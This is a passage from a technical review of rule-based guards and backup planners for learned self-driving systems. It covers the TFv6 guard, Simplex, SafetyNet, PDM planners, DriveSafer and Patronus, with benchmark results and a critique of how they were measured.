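| Steering at speed | The car is turning too sharply for its speed | Limits the steering |

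The rules use the detected objects, overhead map of the scene, planned path and radar data that TFv6 already has, so the guard needs no training of its own.

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit on the throttle and brake. It calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, then compares that with the car's actual speed:

*v*_stop = √(2·*a*·*d*)

limit = (*v*_stop − *v*)/*v*_scale, kept between −1 and 1

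Here *a* is the assumed braking rate, *d* is the distance to the stop line minus a safety buffer, *v* is the car's speed, and *v*_scale is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a command.

Suppose the car has 18 metres left and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 18) = 12 metres per second. If it is travelling at 15 metres per second and the scaling speed is 5, the limit is (12 − 15)/5 = −0.6. If the model commands +0.3, a light press on the throttle, the guard replaces it with −0.6, which is firm braking. If the model is already braking at −0.8, the guard changes nothing. At 11 metres per second, the limit would be +0.2, so the guard would only ease the throttle from 0.3 to 0.2.

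Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the guard's corrections as safe by construction if perception is correct, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. At 13 metres per second the limit is −0.2, a fifth of full braking, which probably provides less than the deceleration of about 4.7 metres per second squared needed to stop within 18 metres. The limit tightens as the car approaches the line, but the car still runs slightly too fast until then, and the safety buffer has to cover the extra stopping distance.

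The red-light limit also depends on the software's confidence that the light is red. When confidence is low, the car slows instead of stopping. This avoids sudden stops for lights that turn out to be green, but it weakens the rule when perception is poor.

The steering rule comes from a simple model of a turning car, in which sideways acceleration is roughly *v*²·δ/*L*, where *v* is the car's speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* is the distance between the axles. If the axles are 3 metres apart and sideways acceleration is capped at 4 metres per second squared, the wheels may turn by 6.9 degrees at 10 metres per second but only 1.7 degrees at 20. The cap is meant to apply only when the car would otherwise lose control, but a cap set too low would block the hard swerves that Tesla wants to allow.

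### Finding obstacles with cameras and radar

The obstacle rule is the most important of the five. The guard brakes only for things inside a corridor around the model's planned path. A cruder version that used a fixed box in front of the car would also brake for parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on a bend. When the planned path steers around something, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the detour.

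Inside the corridor, the guard checks for obstacles in two ways. The camera channel takes objects that the model has recognised and uses radar to add their speed. The radar channel treats any solid object as an obstacle, whether or not the model recognises it. The guard applies the stricter of the two channels' limits, and it briefly keeps a confirmed obstacle in memory after it drops out of view.

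The radar channel can detect obstacles missing from the model's list of objects, as happened with TransFuser++. Radar can detect a hay bale or a painted wall without identifying it.

The safe gap comes from the RSS formula, simplified to assume that the car doesn't speed up before it starts to brake. This is reasonable here because the guard also blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away.

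### Choosing the nearest permitted command

Together, the limits define a region of permitted commands. If the model's command *x*₀ lies outside that region, the guard picks the closest permitted command, which is the *x* that minimises ½‖*x* − *x*₀‖². This operation is a projection onto the region.

The calculation is simple because each rule limits only one of the two numbers. Suppose the model outputs +0.3 for the throttle and −0.1 for the steering. If the strictest throttle limit is −0.6 and the steering may be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, the nearest permitted command changes the throttle to −0.6, which brakes the car, and leaves the steering at −0.1.

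A permitted command passes through unchanged, and engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it. But the guard can only slow the car or soften its steering, so it can't steer around an obstacle.

### Fewer collisions on unfamiliar routes

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded model three times on each Fail2Drive route. The table shows the results on the 100 unfamiliar routes.

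| Measure | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points; the paper's headline figure of 15% is the relative improvement. Gerstenecker and colleagues' hand-written planner, which reads the simulator's true state, succeeded on 95.3% of these routes, so the guard closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between the learned driver and that planner.

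The guard also reduced the drop in combined score from familiar to unfamiliar routes, from 18.4% to 9.8%. Part of that reduction comes from a lower score on familiar routes. If that score had stayed at 91.7, the drop would have been 12.1%.

Collisions with fixed objects fell the most. In one of the paper's examples, TFv6 accelerated towards an unfamiliar object, and in another it accelerated towards a painted wall that it treated as open road. In both cases, the radar channel detected the obstacle when the camera channel did not, and the guard intervened.

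Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested all five rules together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. The researchers also don't report results by kind of hazard. Fail2Drive has about six unfamiliar routes for each of its 17 kinds of change, so completely solving one kind could raise the overall success rate by up to about 6 points. Much of the gain could therefore come from a few situations that suit radar well.

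### Slower driving and Bench2Drive

The guard made the car slower. Minimum-speed infractions rose to 92.0% of routes, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, or about 15 to 24 drives in 300. Collisions of the three types fell by a total of about 36 per 300 drives, so the guard added roughly one timeout for every two collisions it avoided.

On familiar routes, where TFv6 already drove well, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3% and the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues treat this loss as a measure of how often the guard intervened unnecessarily. It probably understates that, because a needless slowdown doesn't affect the success rate if the car still finishes the route. Any collisions the guard prevented on these routes would also have raised the scores, hiding some of the effect of unnecessary interventions.

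The team also tested the guard on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes. Jia, Yang and colleagues designed it (*Bench2Drive*, 2024) because earlier tests used routes several kilometres long, on which the driving score varied too much to compare models. For example, if each red light a car runs multiplies its score by 0.7, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no violations, 63 with one and 44.1 with two. Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long and have one hazard each. They cover 44 kinds of situation, such as a cut-in or a blocked lane, with five routes for each.

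These routes test driving in familiar conditions more than the ability to handle surprises. *Bench2Drive* provides training data from the same 44 kinds of situation it tests, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that models have driven in the test towns during training. A good guard should therefore have little to correct on Bench2Drive.

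With the guard, TFv6's driving score on Bench2Drive fell from 94.5 to 89, and its success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Performance also fell on the familiar Fail2Drive routes, but the Bench2Drive figures are puzzling. Bench2Drive scores every successful route 100, so a model that succeeds on 99.0% of routes must have a driving score of at least 99. The 99.0% is also far above the 86.8% that Nguyen and colleagues reported for TFv6, and above the 96.6% of the expert program used to train it.

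One likely reason for the low driving scores is the penalty for slow driving. CARLA can multiply a score by as little as 0.7 when a car is too slow. Bench2Drive ignores this penalty, but Patiño Idarraga and colleagues may have left it in. That wouldn't explain the 99.0% success rate, which suggests that they defined success differently or used different routes. The Bench2Drive result is therefore reasonable evidence that the guard worsens driving performance, but not of how much.

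### How much of the gain comes from the guard

The comparison may not isolate the guard's effect. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the figures for TFv6 alone from the public Fail2Drive leaderboard. They attribute every difference to the guard because both versions use the same released weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But Nguyen and colleagues averaged the results of three separately trained copies of TFv6 to get the baseline, so the comparison holds only if the guarded runs used the same copies in the same setup.

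This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, which was 10.6 points on Fail2Drive. On Bench2Drive, success rates typically differed by about 0.7 points between separately trained copies of the best TFv6 model, and by up to 3.6 points between copies of other TFv6 versions. Running TFv6 without the guard on the same machines would be a simple way to settle the question.

The collision counts are also small. Three runs on 100 routes make 300 drives, so the percentages correspond to the counts below. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated as if all the drives were independent.

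| Result | TFv6 alone | With the guard | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drives | 212 | 244 | 4 to 17 more |
| Drives with a fixed-object collision | 45 | 23 | 2 to 12 fewer |
| Drives with a pedestrian collision | 19 | 9 | 0 to 7 fewer |
| Drives with a vehicle collision | 14 | 10 | 4 fewer to 2 more |

The evidence that the guard helped is good for overall success and for fixed objects, borderline for pedestrians and weak for vehicles. The headline claim that the guard cut collisions "by up to 53%" comes from the pedestrian result, a difference of ten drives. The true uncertainty may be larger, because three drives on the same route are likely to end in similar ways. But both versions drove the same routes, so a route-by-route comparison could narrow the intervals.

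Slower driving might also explain some of the improvement. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested one trained model on Bench2Drive with different ways of choosing among the speeds it rated safe. The model succeeded on 49.1% of routes when it took the median speed, but on only 40.5% when it took the highest. Running TFv6 without the guard but with a lower target speed everywhere would be a useful control. If that version avoided as many collisions as the guarded one, less of the improvement could be attributed to the five rules.

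The whole experiment took place in one simulator, CARLA, which matters particularly for radar. CARLA's radar measures speed exactly, works equally well in rain and fog, and produces none of the false echoes that real radar gets from the ground or from signals bouncing off several surfaces. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the benefit of radar in their own CARLA tests as an upper limit. The guard's corridor removes echoes from beside the road, but a false echo in the lane would make the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers could require a stronger signal before braking, but the car might then miss real obstacles.

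Tuning can also make rules look more general than they are. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised a learned parking system's successes from 327 to 375 of 384 attempts. They set their rules by hand to correct failures they had observed, such as late braking, and the rules used exact positions from the simulator. All the attempts took place in one car park, so Gao and colleagues don't claim the result would carry over to another. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues based their rules on general physics and say they didn't tune the guard to Fail2Drive, which makes their result more likely to carry over to other hazards in CARLA.

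*AutoAgent0* tested rule checks with a simple fallback on a different learned driver, SparseDriveV2. On Fail2Drive, they cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. In a separate comparison on 80 unfamiliar routes, a braking layer based only on RSS reduced success from 52.5% to 45.0%. That layer could act only when its plan scored higher than the learned driver's, so it was a weaker test of RSS than a layer that could always overrule the driver. Rules seem to reduce collisions fairly reliably, so that part of the result is likely to hold elsewhere, but whether the car then finishes its route depends on what it can see and what it can do after braking.

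### Missed obstacles and missing paths

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the guard, like RSS, depends on the perception system's output. Radar does not help when the model classifies a red light as green.

In the SparseDriveV2 experiments, the same rules worked better when the developers gave them more accurate perception data. Success rose from 60.0% to 74.0%, and collisions fell from 0.095 to 0.050 per route. The improved data added missed objects and removed false detections, so the car also made fewer needless stops.

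The guard's other limit is that it can only reject the model's commands and can't plan a safe path itself. In one of the paper's examples, TFv6 plans a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command lets the car make progress, so the guard stops it and the drive ends in a timeout. A person might wait for a gap or return to the original lane, but the guard can't plan either manoeuvre.

Some newer systems add the missing manoeuvres. *AutoAgent0* can creep forward, reverse or steer around an obstacle, and checks each plan against rules before the car follows it. Adding these manoeuvres raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 74.0% to 83.4%, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Choosing the manoeuvre also requires a vision-language model that takes seconds to respond, which is too slow for an emergency.

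*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines learned drivers with hand-written driving skills. During a merge, for example, the learned model can steer while a separate program controls the speed. On 36 long routes that the team had not used in development, the system raised the driving score of SimLingo, a learned driver, from 22 to 47. Systems like this do much more of the driving than a guard that adjusts one command at a time, so they also contain more software that could choose a dangerous manoeuvre.

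### Should a stop count as much as a collision?

The guard raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes by 10.6 points but the driving score by only 0.5. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring method, which deducts points for a stalled car as well as for a crash. They argue that tests of rare hazards should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome, rather than deduct different amounts for them from the same score.

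CARLA's penalties support their complaint. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, with a vehicle by 0.60 and with a fixed object by 0.65. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route therefore scores higher than one that stops safely just before halfway and stays there, a ranking that no reasonable safety measure would produce.

A high driving score can therefore hide many failures. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, TFv6 scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive but succeeded on only 86.8% of routes. Since each successful route scores 100, the failed routes must have averaged about 64 points, roughly the score for a car that hits something and keeps driving.

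Jia and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the driving score punishes infractions so heavily that it encourages excessive caution. Both complaints can be right, because the effect depends on the length of the route. Stopping early can lose more points than a crash on a short route with one hazard, but on a long route with many hazards, penalties multiply and stopping can score higher than finishing. For example, a car that parks after covering 60% of the route without a fault scores 60. If it instead continues, hits a vehicle and runs a red light before finishing, it scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

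The success rate doesn't distinguish between a permanent stop and a collision either, since both count as failures. The guard therefore can't have raised it by replacing crashes with stops. More cars reached the end without an infraction, which is the best evidence that the guard did more than stop the car in front of every hazard.

Penalties for slow driving may also have kept the driving score flat. Without the guard, TFv6 succeeded on 93.3% of familiar Fail2Drive routes but had a driving score of only 90.2. As on Bench2Drive, the score can be lower than the success rate only if successful drives can lose points, most likely for driving slowly. The guard caused many more minimum-speed infractions, so penalties on slow but successful drives probably cancelled some of the benefit of avoiding collisions. Slow progress is a real drawback, but it is a different problem from being permanently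 stuck.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues are right that points for progress shouldn't make up for hitting a person. But counting only collisions would also be a mistake, because a car that never moved would get a perfect score. A better test would report collisions by severity, along with the share of routes completed, the number of permanent stops and the time lost. It would also record where the car stopped, because a timeout shows only that the car failed to arrive. Waiting behind a wall is usually safe, but a car that stops partway into the oncoming lane may be hit by another vehicle.

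## Learned planners with a rule-based planner as backup

The guard on TFv6 could stop the car in front of an obstacle but couldn't plan a way past it. A backup planner can, because it is a complete second planner, usually hand-written. When a check rejects the learned planner's trajectory, the backup supplies its own. The check has to act early enough that the backup still has a safe option.

### The Simplex design

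Control engineers dealt with this problem long before self-driving cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design for replacing control software while the system it controls keeps running. The usual protection against failure was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the output that most of them produced. But copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails.

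Simplex instead combines a controller simple enough to trust with one that performs well but is too complex to verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a program sorts lists quickly, but nobody can prove that it always sorts them correctly. Bubble sort is slow but simple, and it is easy to prove correct. The system runs the fast program with a time limit and then checks that its output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the output is late or out of order, bubble sort sorts the list instead. A small verified component stops the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

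A steering command is harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. If so, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. It has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

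The safety check has to account for what the car could do before the next check. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 30 metres away, and its backup planner can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car could stop in 22.5 metres, so a check of its present state would pass. But if the learned planner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second before the next check, the car will be about 22 metres from the lorry and need almost 26 to stop. A Simplex switch would have to reject that acceleration whenever the lorry was less than about 33 metres away.

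Sha also requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. The first condition is hard to meet in a car, where both planners often use the same perception system, so its errors can affect both.

### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet tested a learned planner with a rule-based backup on public roads. They trained the planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A separate perception system gave it the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights, so it was not fully end-to-end.

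Before the car followed a trajectory, the backup layer made three kinds of check:

- **Physical limits:** whether the car could follow the trajectory without excessive acceleration, sharp steering or sudden changes in either.
- **Traffic rules:** whether it would run a red light or stop sign, fail to give way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk:** whether it would overlap with the predicted position of another road user, or come too close in distance or time.

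If a trajectory failed any check, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane. Some held a steady speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some made an emergency stop. The layer applied the same checks to these alternatives, then chose the permitted one closest to the rejected trajectory:

τ = argmin over τ_i of ‖τ_learned − τ_i‖₂

Here τ_learned is the learned planner's trajectory, and each τ_i is a permitted alternative. For example, if the learned planner cuts a corner too tightly, the substitute trajectory may follow the lane around the corner instead of stopping the car.

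The team tested the system in simulations built from 80 hours of recorded driving not used in training. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the recorded human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The "collisions" that fell by 95% were cases where the car came within 5 centimetres of another road user, a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road. One of the main reasons for using the backup was that the learned planner left the drivable surface, often by cutting a corner. Some of the 91.5 collisions were therefore probably brushes with a kerb, and Vitelli and colleagues don't give separate totals for road edges and road users.

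The simulation also used the recorded output of the car's perception system. If the system had missed an object on the road, the simulation would omit it too, and the test couldn't count a collision with it. The result is good evidence that the backup corrects bad plans when the perception system detects what is around the car. Even then, the collision rate was 4.6 per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles.

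With the backup, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners that had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and drove badly alone. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely test immature planners with the backup in place. But a low collision rate for the combined system is therefore weak evidence that its learned planner drives well alone.

The remaining failures included one that Simplex is meant to prevent. The learned planner brought the car close to the oncoming lane, and the layer accepted the plan. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the backup could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. SafetyNet checked that each trajectory looked safe given the predicted traffic, but not that the backup would still have a good option if the prediction was wrong.

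In San Francisco, the car drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers. It merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The backup was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The trial shows that the design could work in busy traffic, but it was far too short to measure safety. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

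### The hand-written planner that won nuPlan

SafetyNet's developers used the learned planner for normal driving because they expected it to improve with data and handle complex traffic better than rules. A 2023 competition on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, cast doubt on whether learned planners were better even in ordinary traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) found that a simple car-following rule from 2000 outperformed every learned planner it tested in closed-loop driving.

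The rule, called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), keeps the car on the centre line of its lane and sets its acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the greatest acceleration allowed, *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is its target speed, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* is the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With *a* = 1.5, *v* = 10, *v*₀ = 15, δ = 4 and a margin of 15 metres, the car accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared when the gap is 30 metres and brakes at 2.2 metres per second squared when the gap is 10 metres.

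IDM scored 77 out of 100 in simulations where other vehicles reacted to the car, compared with 72 for the best learned planner in the test. Dauner and colleagues then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It works in five steps:

1. It predicts the movements of other road users by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
2. It creates 15 possible trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side.
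3. It simulates how the car would follow each one over four seconds.
4. It scores them for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
5. If even the best trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

The competition also rewarded planners for predicting where the recorded human driver would go over the next eight seconds, and PDM-Closed did this poorly. So the researchers added a small neural network to it to make PDM-Hybrid. An early version won the competition against 24 other teams.

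PDM-Hybrid combines a rule-based planner with a learned network, but the network contributed nothing to the driving. The network changed only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, while the simulator steered the car using only the first two seconds. Adding the network raised the prediction score from 42 to 84 and left the driving score at 92. When the researchers let the network change the whole trajectory, the driving score fell to 58.

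PDM-Closed's score also calls for some caution, because its method for choosing trajectories closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula, so it optimised almost exactly what the test measured. It also received a detailed map and the exact positions of all recorded objects, with no detection errors. The result shows that simple rules can handle ordinary traffic very well when given that information.

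### How interPlan exposed the rules' limits

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its high score was also a sign that nuPlan rarely required much more than following a lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues modified real nuPlan scenes to create 80 harder ones. They added roadworks, crashed vehicles, parked cars and pedestrians who stepped out near bus stops, and gave the car destinations that required lane changes. A car that caused a collision or got stuck behind an obstacle scored zero for that scene.

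| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | Hand-written | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned scoring of generated trajectories | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

Every planner lost more than half its score. The hand-written planners still did better than the learned ones, but partly because they stayed safely in their lanes. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, PDM-Closed had no collisions but never reached the required lane. With an added lane-change rule, IDM reached it 52% of the time but had collisions in 20% of these scenes. Some of the collisions happened because the rule was based on the wrong assumption that a vehicle approaching from behind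 would brake.

PDM-Closed also did worse than plain IDM with pedestrians who stepped into the road, scoring 48 to IDM's 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this partly to PDM-Closed evaluating possible speeds over only two seconds. In two of the ten scenes, a collision was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within that range. In another, it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them. A backup planner with this weakness would fail in such scenes even if the switch to it worked perfectly.

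The researchers then asked a language model to choose a manoeuvre once a second from a short list, such as merging left, overtaking or waiting, while PDM-Closed planned the exact path ten times a second. With a small Llama model, this raised the score from 42 to 53, and the car reached the right lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes, but collisions in those scenes rose from none to 13%. A larger Llama model scored only 48. Language models that planned the path directly scored no more than 22. These 2024 results come from much weaker models than today's, but they suggest that rules and learned models are useful for different parts of the task, since the language model could choose a manoeuvre that PDM-Closed lacked but was much worse at carrying it out.

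### Children, deer and drunk pedestrians in simulation

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) presented a harder comparison. It added people, animals and vehicles with unusual behaviour to more than 230 real nuPlan scenes, such as a child running after a ball or a drunk person staggering into the road. A vision-language model used written instructions to decide how each person would move, and a separate model turned those decisions into realistic paths.

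Each planner's score for a run was the share of the route it completed multiplied by a measure of how well it stayed on the road, or zero if it caused a collision. The table gives averages from 0 to 1, where "safety" combines avoiding at-fault collisions with staying on the road.

| Planner | Overall | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.644 | 0.767 | 0.855 |
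| PLUTO | 0.616 | 0.664 | 0.924 |
| IDM | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| PlanTF | 0.380 | 0.459 | 0.861 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.935 |
| GC-PGP | 0.258 | 0.432 | 0.604 |
| UrbanDriver | 0.242 | 0.301 | 0.890 |

The difference between the two PDM planners is too small to show that learning helped, especially since the learned part of PDM-Hybrid doesn't affect the next two seconds of driving. PLUTO, a planner trained by imitation, came close to the PDM planners overall because it made more progress, though its safety score was lower. Diffusion Planner made the most progress but scored lower overall than the basic car-following rule, because it caused more collisions or left the road more often.

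The simulator gave the planners the map, the route and the tracked positions of other road users, so these failures don't come from errors in perception. The planners still had to anticipate how others would move. PDM-Closed assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, which is a poor assumption for a child chasing a ball or a darting deer. It also can't change lanes to get around an obstacle. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving, which includes little such behaviour.

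The best planner's safety score of 0.774 means it had at-fault collisions in at most 23% of runs, and possibly fewer, because leaving the road also lowers the score. Even without safety failures, its progress score of 0.856 would have kept the overall score well below 1.

Some of the difficulty may be artificial. To give every planner the same test and save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' movements in advance, so a pedestrian wouldn't stop or step back when the car came close. In a separate check on ten kinds of scene, the simulated characters did what the researchers intended in 89% of runs. The comparison also didn't include a human driver or expert program, so it's unclear how close to 1 a good driver could get.

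A second set of scenes tested judgement, such as obeying a police officer or keeping away from a burning vehicle. Adding a language model to IDM raised its overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. When the language model could also stop the car, the penalty for entering places the car should avoid fell from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress fell from 0.600 to 0.395 and the overall score dropped to 0.309. As with the guard on TFv6, extra caution prevented some errors but also kept the car from getting where it needed to go.

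### DriveSafer's search for a safer path

A system can look for a safer version of the learned planner's path instead of switching to another planner. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, May 2026) applied this idea to DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that plans from camera and lidar data. Rajkumar also worked on the 1995 Simplex design.

DriveSafer adds penalties to the model's training for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly, and trains the model to predict where others will go. While the car is driving, DriveSafer creates variations on the model's preferred path by changing its heading or speed by 5%, or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, scores all these paths against the map and the predicted traffic, and picks the safest. A sideways shift of a few tens of centimetres can keep a wheel off the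 pavement.

The researchers tested it on NAVSIM, a set of recorded real scenes. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it scored zero, for example because the car would hit something or leave the road. These failures fell from 653 to 340 across 12,146 scenes, a 48% reduction.

Nearly all the improvement came from staying on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer has a map of the drivable area, so it can reliably reject a path that crosses the edge. To prevent a collision, it must also correctly predict what other people will do.

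Sural and Rajkumar report the combined gain from the new training and the check while driving, so their results don't show how much came from each. Only the check is part of a rule layer. NAVSIM also scores a four-second plan from a recorded scene, so it can't show whether choosing a slightly different path leads to trouble later. DriveSafer needs an accurate enough position estimate to place the car within its lane, or the map could make it reject a good path.

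### A backup that understands right of way

A backup also has to determine which traffic rules apply. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, built one that can reason about right of way, including the special rules for ambulances. Their system uses TransFuser++, one of the models tested in Fail2Drive, for ordinary driving and switches to a hand-written planner when it rates TransFuser++'s planned path as too risky.

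The system stores facts about the scene as a network of linked objects, such as "this ambulance is approaching this junction". It applies written rules to those facts, and some rules override others. For example, the car normally has priority at a junction, but not if an ambulance is less than 20 metres from the junction or likely to reach it within ten seconds.

The system then turns its conclusions into a map of risk around the car. Risk is highest at the centre of each road user and falls smoothly with distance. Junctions where the car must give way also carry risk. If the highest risk along the learned path exceeds 0.7, the backup takes over. For an ordinary car rated as low risk, the risk peaks at 2 and falls to 0.7 about 1.4 standard deviations from the car's centre. For an ambulance, it peaks at 4 and stays above 0.7 out to about 1.9 standard deviations, so the backup takes over sooner.

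The backup uses model predictive control, which repeatedly recalculates the least risky path over the next few seconds as the scene changes. The researchers tested the system in 160 runs in the CARLA simulator, each with a car or ambulance running a red light. The runs covered every combination of four junctions, four starting distances, five speeds and the two kinds of vehicle.

| Crashes in 160 runs | TransFuser++ | TransFuser++ with the backup | TFv6 |
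|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With trees or fences | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The paper reports an 89% reduction in collisions, but this counts only collisions with the other vehicle. The backup caused seven new crashes by steering away so sharply that the car couldn't follow the planned path. If all crashes count equally, adding the backup to TransFuser++ reduced the total from 48 to 12, or by 75%. TFv6, a newer learned model, did at least as well in this test without a backup, with eight crashes.

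The seven crashes contradict the central assumption of Simplex, that engineers can trust the backup controller. SafetyNet checked whether the car could physically follow its substitute trajectories. The backup in these crashes used a model of the car's motion with limits on steering, but the controller carrying out its plans couldn't achieve the steering angles they required.

The switch could also check only as far ahead as TransFuser++'s planned path, which was 12.5 metres long. At the backup's top speed of 15 metres per second, the car needs 14 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared. The risk around an object makes the warning come somewhat earlier, but not necessarily early enough for a fast-moving vehicle. The whole system also ran slower than real time and took some of its information, including which vehicles were ambulances, directly from the simulator.

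### Patronus and the problem of slow reasoning

*Patronus* (Pal, 2026) partly reverses the roles. A hand-written planner proposes up to six trajectories, such as keeping to the lane, moving slightly left or stopping, and removes those that would bring the car too close to an obstacle. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a large model that can explain its driving decisions, then chooses from the rest. If the car gets stuck, the model can suggest a sequence of slow moves to free it.

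The model takes 8 to 24 seconds to produce an answer, typically about 11, while the car's controls update 20 times a second. Patronus therefore drives using the latest available answer. A separate rule applies the brakes if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, whatever the model has chosen.

The 1.5-second limit is fixed, so it works better at some speeds than others. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared has enough warning to stop for a stationary object from speeds up to 24 metres per second (54 miles per hour). On a wet road where it can brake at only 5, that maximum speed falls to 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour). Pal plans to make the limit depend on speed.

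Patronus has no benchmark scores yet. Pal instead audited 36 simulated drives, with about 33 minutes of driving in total, and found that much of the safety design didn't work as intended:

- One check was meant to block risky requests from the model, but it never triggered. Other software converted requests to brake or swerve into approved options before they reached the check.
- The car followed the default option of keeping to its lane 91% of the time.
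- The car asked the model for an escape plan eight times and received one it could use three times. It spent 23% of all driving time waiting for these plans.
- Four of the 36 drives included a collision.

Some of the causes were ordinary software faults. For example, the program cut off the instructions to the model at 1,200 characters, which could remove the list of available trajectories. The planner had perfect information about nearby objects, so the audit didn't test what happens when perception fails.

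The audit gives no evidence that Patronus prevents crashes, because it didn't compare the system with the hand-written planner alone. It does show that designers need to test the connection between the two planners as carefully as the planners themselves. Patronus was designed to check every risky request, but in the running software those requests bypassed the check.

### NVIDIA's parallel systems

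NVIDIA's production design for Mercedes runs a learned policy and a conventional system at the same time, and an evaluator switches to the conventional system when the learned policy's confidence drops. This should save time in an emergency, because the backup can have a plan ready before the switch.

There appear to be no published figures for how often the evaluator switches, how many switches are unnecessary or how many crashes the design prevents. NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo-R1 are for a learned model on its own, so they don't measure any of these.

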